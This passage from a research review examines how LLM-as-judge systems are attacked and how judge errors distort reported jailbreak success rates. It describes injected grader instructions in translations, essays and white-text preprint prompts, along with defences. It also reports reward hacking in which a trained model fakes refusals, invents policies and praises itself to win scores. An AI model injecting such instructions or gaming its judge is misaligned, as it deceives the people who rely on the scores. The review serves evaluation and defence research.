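- GCG is the gradient search that Zou and colleagues used to find jailbreak suffixes.
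- AutoDAN combines and mutates promising texts, like a breeding programme, with the aim of keeping them readable.

The earlier version of RobustJudge gives results for each method on translations, with five open judges. The average success rates across these judges were as follows.

| Attack | Answers scored singly | Answers compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Combined template, no search | 97% | 45% |
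| PAIR | 85% | 26% |
| TAP | 58% | 26% |
| GCG | 30% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 13% |

None of the borrowed methods beat a template that anyone could paste into an answer. GCG, one of the best-known jailbreak methods, slightly lowered the average score from three of the five judges. Raina and colleagues also found it less effective than their simple word-by-word search.

A likely reason is that the judge also grades the text that carries the attack. A jailbreak suffix can be gibberish because nobody assesses the prompt's writing, but gibberish makes a translation worse. The injected text therefore has to raise the score by more than the damage to the answer lowers it. The adaptation may also have been rough, since the sample texts that Li and colleagues print for PAIR and TAP still mention sensitive words or forbidden behaviour, which are relevant to a chatbot's refusals but not to a translation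 score.

### Defences and their costs

Some defences change what the judge reads. An operator can put markers around the answer, repeat the grading task after it, or warn the judge that the answer may contain instructions. Retokenization randomly splits words into unusual pieces to break up patterns that an attack depends on. None of these defences requires an extra model call.

Other defences try to detect an attack before grading. One measures the perplexity of the whole answer, or of a few sentences at a time. Perplexity is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Another defence asks a language model whether the answer is meant to change the grading task, which requires one extra call per check.

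Retokenization left the lowest attack success rate, 16.79%, but the judge kept only 29.67% of its usefulness on honest answers. Scrambled words make it harder for a judge to assess fluency and style accurately. For this reason, Raina and colleagues had already objected to defences that paraphrase or filter the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that no defence was best for security, usefulness and cost together. They didn't test attackers who knew which defence they faced.

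Using perplexity to detect attacks would produce many false alarms where attacks are rare. Raina and colleagues used it to separate texts with and without their attack phrases, and reported F1 scores (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of about 0.70 to 0.82. Half of the texts in this test contained an attack, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67. Even at one of the best settings, the detector wrongly flagged about 23% of honest texts. If one text in 100 contained an attack, it would raise about 27 false alarms for each attack it caught.

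Using several judges is more promising. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack based on automated search succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three different models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. But a majority vote only helps if the attack fails on most members. If an attack has a 40% chance of working on each of seven judges independently, it wins the vote 29% of the time, but with a 60% chance it wins 71% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks developed on one model worked on others 50% to 63% of the time, so a committee of similar models could offer little protection.

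Li and colleagues also tested a deployed judge, Alibaba's PAI Judge, and its Plus version. The fixed templates they tried hardly changed the scores, but combining automated search with irrelevant padding could raise the score of a flawed answer considerably. The scores also changed erratically as the padding changed. This result comes from a single answer, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. The researchers reported the weakness to Alibaba before publishing.

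### School essays and scientific papers

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could grade Estonian essays from national trial exams, comparing the models' scores with those of two human graders. The models did fairly well, and more than half of GPT-4.1's total scores for ninth-grade essays fell within the range of the human scores.

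The researchers then picked 100 ninth-grade essays at random and added a one-sentence instruction to each, ordering the grader to give the maximum score. GPT-4.1 graded nine aspects of each essay separately, from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 27. The instruction raised the total by an average of 6.43 points. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

Karjus and colleagues describe most of the gains as small, but the 6.43-point gain is more than twice GPT-4.1's average error on these essays. GPT-4.1 normally gave ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points, so the average score could rise by only about 9.2. If the sample was typical, the injected sentence achieved roughly 70% of that possible gain. The researchers tested only this model and this sentence, using a grading prompt with no protection against injections, and they don't claim that the test was systematic.

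They propose that a person and a machine each grade the essay, with a moderator to settle large disagreements. The person would probably notice an instruction to the grader in the essay. Comparing the two scores alone would be a less reliable way to catch it. Estonia's final-year exam currently goes to a third grader if the first two differ by more than 30%, or about 8 points on a 27-point scale. An average injection could stay below that threshold and still raise the mean of the two grades by about 3 points.

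Human review is less useful if the instruction is invisible. In a scientific paper, an author can write it in white letters on a white background, so that a reviewer won't see it but a program that extracts the text will pass it to the model. In 2025, journalists found preprints containing such hidden instructions, including some for AI reviewers to write a positive review. These cases show that some authors expected reviewers to use language models, but not whether the instructions changed any decisions. Converting each page to an image and reading the text from it would remove the white letters, but not a visible instruction.

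### Models that learn to exploit a judge

A model can learn to manipulate a judge without a person designing the attack. When developers use a judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, training reinforces whatever raises the scores, including tricks. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up but the quality it should measure does not.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, then used these judges to train other models. They evaluated the trained models with gpt-oss-120b itself. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models eventually got nearly perfect scores from them but low scores from gpt-oss-120b, which revealed reward hacking.

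With small judges that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, because a version of Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It claimed that a policy forbade the task, marked its response as finished, and then added an invented policy and an assessment praising the refusal. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers read used this strategy. This differs from a jailbreak because the model got high scores for refusing requests it should have answered.

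The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it scored only 39%. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86% on those prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3. Comparing answers is therefore not a reliable defence against a model trained to win such comparisons, even though it resisted the four-word phrases.

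Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's grading instructions several times to warn against the pattern, but none of the warnings worked, even though OpenAI had trained the model to resist prompt injection. The pattern took many hundreds of training steps to appear, and versions trained from two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so reinforcement learning doesn't always find a pattern this effective.

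Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first. Their judges checked answers to maths problems against a reference, and some accepted meaningless responses, such as a single punctuation mark, as correct. A model can only learn such a trick if it sometimes produces the response and the judge sometimes accepts it. The researchers therefore calculated each trick's "exposure",

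N · p · f

where N is the number of answers per training step (256 here), p is the share of answers in which the model uses the trick, and f is the share that the judge accepts. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the model should exploit the first one sooner although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

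In the 12 main training runs where the model exploited the judge, the trick with the highest exposure always came first. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked the right trick in only six. Models exploited judges only when the problems were hard. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and gives a rewarded answer a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the eight that earned a reward. If a trick is the only rewarded answer, its weight is about 2.5. If six of the eight earned a reward, each has a weight of about 0.5. A model that can't solve a problem therefore learns much more from a trick that works.

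Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model a little to use the tricks, because the original model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. Without this step, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. The formula predicts which available trick will become dominant, but not how often models discover such tricks unaided.

### Do translation and fine-tuning have counterparts?

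Translating an injected instruction could make an attack on a judge more or less effective. A judge that learned to ignore such instructions mainly in English might still follow them in Zulu, an example of mismatched generalization. It might also understand Zulu too poorly to follow them. The studies above don't test this. Karjus and colleagues found that an English instruction worked in Estonian essays, but they didn't compare it with an Estonian one. Li and colleagues included Yoruba, a low-resource language, among their translation tasks, but they averaged its results with those for German and Chinese when they compared judges' instructions. A direct test would keep the graded text the same and translate only the injected instruction.

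None of these studies tests deliberately fine-tuning a judge to favour certain answers, which would be the closest equivalent of fine-tuning a model to stop refusing. It would require access to the judge's weights or training data, which the attackers in these studies don't have.

There is some evidence that training a model for a useful skill can accidentally make it easier to exploit, just as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Lyu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted the single punctuation mark as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. A test on ordinary answers would have missed this weakness.

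In RobustJudge, Li and colleagues compared attacks on ten models. Judges fine-tuned for grading had an average attack success rate of 75.5%, almost the same as the 75.6% for general-purpose models, although attacks changed the fine-tuned judges' scores about twice as much. One fine-tuned judge, JudgeLM-13B, had the lowest success rate of the ten, at 62.3%, but the researchers had no untuned version to compare it with, so they couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had made it more robust.

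## Errors in the judges that decide whether a jailbreak worked

LLM judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to manipulate them, and these mistakes affect what researchers believe about jailbreaks. Few studies can pay people to read thousands of responses, so most published success rates depend on an automatic judge. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion researchers care about, such as whether a response breaks a company's policy, from the judge used to approximate it. When the judge's verdicts don't match that criterion, the reported success rate can differ from the true one.

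### Keywords, rubrics and classifiers

The simplest judge is the keyword judge, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. A rubric judge is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled responses to give a verdict directly.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, propose a rubric that gives each response the score

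(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale these ratings to a 0–1 range.

Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to ask the film model who the killer is in a detective film. The model replies, "Of course! In the last scene the detective gathers everyone in the library and names the killer, and nobody sees it coming."

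- A keyword judge finds no refusal and counts a success.
- A StrongREJECT judge might rate the reply 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing, which become 0.25 and 0.5. The score is 0.375, a failure if the cut-off is 0.5.
- A classifier's verdict depends on its training. If it learned to detect any discussion of endings, it counts a success. If it learned to require a full answer, it doesn't.

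The user still doesn't know who the killer is.

### Jailbreaks that get useless answers

Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with people. They applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests and four now outdated models, including one whose developer had removed its safety training. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses, and the median rating served as the correct score, from 0 to 1.

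| Judge | Average error in the score | Rank correlation with people's ordering of the jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with the guide from the 2023 fine-tuning study | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Rubric from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

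The keyword judge overestimated how well the jailbreaks worked by almost half the scale and tended to rank them in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to reduce the model's capabilities the most, an effect called the jailbreak tax. The GPT-4 judge's error of +0.21 can't be applied directly to the fine-tuning results, because Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the maximum score.

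In a larger test with 313 requests, only two of the 37 jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4 and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They don't report a rate, so the true figure is unknown. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success, since Yong and colleagues counted an answer if GPT-4 complied, even if the answer wouldn't help anyone.

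StrongREJECT's advantage came mainly from recognizing harmless responses. Across all responses, its rubric had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the GPT-4 judge. On responses that people considered at least partly harmful, the errors were 0.20 and 0.21, respectively.

### Answers without an open refusal

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested judges only on the harder cases. They sent 60 forbidden requests to GPT-4o-mini under each of 11 jailbreaks, discarded responses with refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if the model had understood the original request and answered it completely. The published scores imply that 73 responses met this standard.

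| Judge | Successes it found | Share of its positive verdicts that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar's rubric | 98.6% | 23.6% | 29.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84.9% | 53.5% | 80.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 25.7% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| Refusal keywords, then Llama Guard | 0% | no positive verdicts | 77.9% |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.3% |

The judge that used Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, never classified a jailbreak as successful. Its accuracy was still 77.9% because 257 of the 330 responses were failures, so a judge can have fairly high accuracy without detecting any successful jailbreaks.

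JailMeter removes irrelevant text before it gives a verdict:

1. A language model splits the response into short pieces.
2. A second step selects the pieces that bear on the original request.
3. Two further steps score the selection for relevance and conciseness. The method revises the selection until relevance − β(1 − conciseness) stops rising, where β sets the penalty for leftover text.
4. A final step decides whether the selected evidence fully answers the request.

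For the detective film, the evidence would be that someone names the killer in a library, which doesn't answer the question. The final step alone was 87.9% accurate, so selecting evidence added about nine percentage points.

Huang and colleagues devised both the judge and the rule for labelling the test responses, which all came from one model. Some rival judges checked for any harmful content rather than a complete answer. JailMeter's score of 97.3% shows that it applies its own rule well, but that rule counts partial answers as failed jailbreaks even though they can still be dangerous.

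### Nine judges on the same responses

*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared nine automatic judges with the majority vote of three people who hadn't seen the automatic verdicts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 120 responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successful jailbreaks that a judge recognizes and the share of failed ones that it recognizes, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

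| Judge | Marked as jailbroken | Balanced accuracy | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 0.922 | 11% | 5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 41.7% | 0.921 | 13% | 3% |
| PAIR's rubric | 34.2% | 0.822 | 31% | 5% |
| TRAP's own judge | 32.5% | 0.737 | 42% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.3% | 0.729 | 2% | 52% |
| AutoDAN's refusal keywords | 79.2% | 0.642 | 5% | 66% |

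Claude Opus 5 marked only 5% as jailbroken, but mainly because it often declined to classify the material at all.

A judge's error rates differ from one set of responses to another. The HarmBench classifier counted 3% of failures as successes here, but about 21% in JailMeter's test, which contained no open refusals and used a stricter rule for success.

The choice of judge also affected which attack ranked first. TRAP, an automated attack, beat four rivals on six of seven models under its own judge. That judge lowers the score when a prompt contains reversed text, even if the answer is fluent and detailed. One rival, FlipAttack, works by reversing text, and it never scored above 1%. In one published example, TRAP's judge rejected a FlipAttack response that seven of the other eight judges counted as a successful jailbreak. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh rescored responses from two of the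 models, no attack ranked first under every judge.

Judges can disagree even when they use the same rubric. The PAIR and TAP judges use the same instructions and inputs, but one scored a response 10 and the other scored it 1.

### Verdicts that depend on presentation

Adding text around an answer can change a judge's verdict on it. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 responses from a public benchmark, half harmful and half refusals. They added nine fixed "wrappers" before or after the responses and counted how often each of eight judges' verdicts changed from correct to incorrect. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed when the input was identical.

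A short refusal placed before an unchanged harmful response had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, flipping 58 of 291 correct verdicts (19.9%) from unsafe to safe, compared with 0.5% from random variation. On Llama Guard 4, a preface claiming an educational purpose flipped 34 of 277 verdicts (12.3%). Most judges changed fewer verdicts. The short refusal flipped only 0.4% of verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, and no wrapper flipped more than 1.2% from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is within its random variation.

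A refusal arguably changes the content of a message as well as its style. Wrappers that added only commentary, such as disclaimers, had smaller effects, with average flip rates of 2.1% on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Llama Guard 4.

Giving GPT-4o-mini a shorter rubric with instructions to ignore tone and framing removed most of the problem, cutting the 19.9% to 1.7%. The original rubric also included an instruction to judge content instead of tone, so a general warning wasn't enough.

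Two people checked 145 items, although one was an author and the other read only 40. They confirmed that 90 of 100 flips were judge errors. In the other ten, the benchmark's label was wrong.

The short refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 39% of responses from Vicuna and 26% from Llama 2, but only 8% from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If models naturally wrote in this style, the judge would wrongly make some look safer than others. The effect might be smaller with current systems, because the tests used old models' responses, about 60% of which broke off mid-sentence, and small or mid-sized general-purpose judges.

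### Correcting a reported success rate

For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues relate the true success rate α to the reported one by

reported rate = α · TPR + (1 − α) · FPR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful jailbreaks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed ones that it counts as successes. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR.

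Suppose a jailbreak makes the film model reveal 40 of 200 endings, a true success rate of 20%. The judge misses 10% of the successes and counts 15% of the failures as successes. It therefore counts 36 real successes and 24 false ones, so the measured rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%.

Solving the equation for α gives the correction:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20

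This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges. Researchers estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of responses.

The human-labeled sample needs to be fairly large. If people label 100 failures and the judge wrongly counts 15 of them as successes, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. Putting those limits into the formula gives a true success rate between 12% and 27%, even if everything else is exact. Errors also grow as TPR − FPR shrinks, because the formula divides by that difference. An error of 3 points in the reported rate becomes 4 points after correction when the difference is 0.75, and 30 points when it is 0.10.

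Using one correction for several models can also give wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that graded answers to ordinary knowledge questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen2.5's. In one comparison, a shared correction ranked the weaker model first with high confidence.

Equal accuracy on both models doesn't prevent this kind of bias. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack has a true success rate of 50% on two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

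Repeated attempts at a request produce more false positives from the judge as well as more real successes. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors, 50 failed attempts would still produce at least one reported success on 64% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this effect for Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

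That study collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT classifier had marked as harmful. People judged only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper prints 78%, but it also reports that labels for greater harm were less common, which is consistent with 22%.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The "coin flip" in the title refers to this difficult selection, from which the classifier had already removed the obvious refusals that make up much of an ordinary test.

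### Judging answers in other languages

A judge may interpret some languages less accurately than English, which could bias results for translation attacks. It may miss a successful attack if it misinterprets the harmful answer. If it counts everything except a clear refusal as a success, it will overstate how well translation works.

Evidence is mixed on how well judges agree with people. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for safe-or-unsafe verdicts, close to the 0.86 in the MultiJail pilot. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o reached only about 0.64 across 12 South Asian languages, although it had to choose among four labels. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 and people agreed on 93.4% of verdicts across ten languages when judging answers from models that also read images.

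Percentages like the last one can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges' verdicts on the same material in English and five translations. In one harm category, most judges' verdicts on safety and refusal often matched across languages, but agreement was very low after allowing for chance. If nearly every answer is safe, a judge can give matching verdicts across languages just by always answering "safe".

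The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how a study counts unclear responses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same Swahili responses from Llama 3 and marked 41% and 42% of them as unsafe. Counting invalid responses as successes too, as some studies do, raises the rates to 72% and 65%.

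Researchers also disagree about whether to translate answers before judging them. The two translation studies from 2023 translated them into English first. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) judged them in the original language because this was more accurate in preliminary tests. A study can't assume that its judge works equally well in every language, yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one multilingual study that reported agreement only on an English benchmark. After a joint test, government institutes from several countries concluded in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that people still need to check subtle or mixed cases.

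### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons are safest when both sides use the same requests, number of tries, definition of success and judge, and the judge's error rates are similar for both. Very large changes can still be convincing when those rates are somewhat uncertain. For example, a single judge gave the maximum harmfulness score to 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers before harmful fine-tuning and 88.8% after it. Judge error alone could explain that rise only if the judge gave the maximum score to most of the new model's harmless answers but almost none of the old model's.

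A difference of 10 or 15 points in success rate between two papers means little if they used different judges, and so does a ranking that changes with the judge. Researchers can compare old and new results by scoring both sets of responses with the same judge, if the earlier study published its responses. A single harmful answer that an expert has checked proves that a model is vulnerable, even without a success rate.

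Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies define what they measure, compare like with like, use requests that are really forbidden, and report judge errors separately for each model and attack. Zhou and colleagues would add how much the score changes when only the presentation does. In practice, a study should report:

- the rule for success, including partial and unclear answers
- the success rate without a jailbreak and the number of tries per request
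- the judge's exact version, instructions and cut-off
- the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, attack and language, based on human labels for responses that it accepted and responses that it rejected
- the raw and corrected success rates, with a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge

Human labels are the main expense. Souly and colleagues spent their $2,500 budget on five ratings for each of 1,361 responses, while Zhou and colleagues ran all their automatic judges for less than $10.
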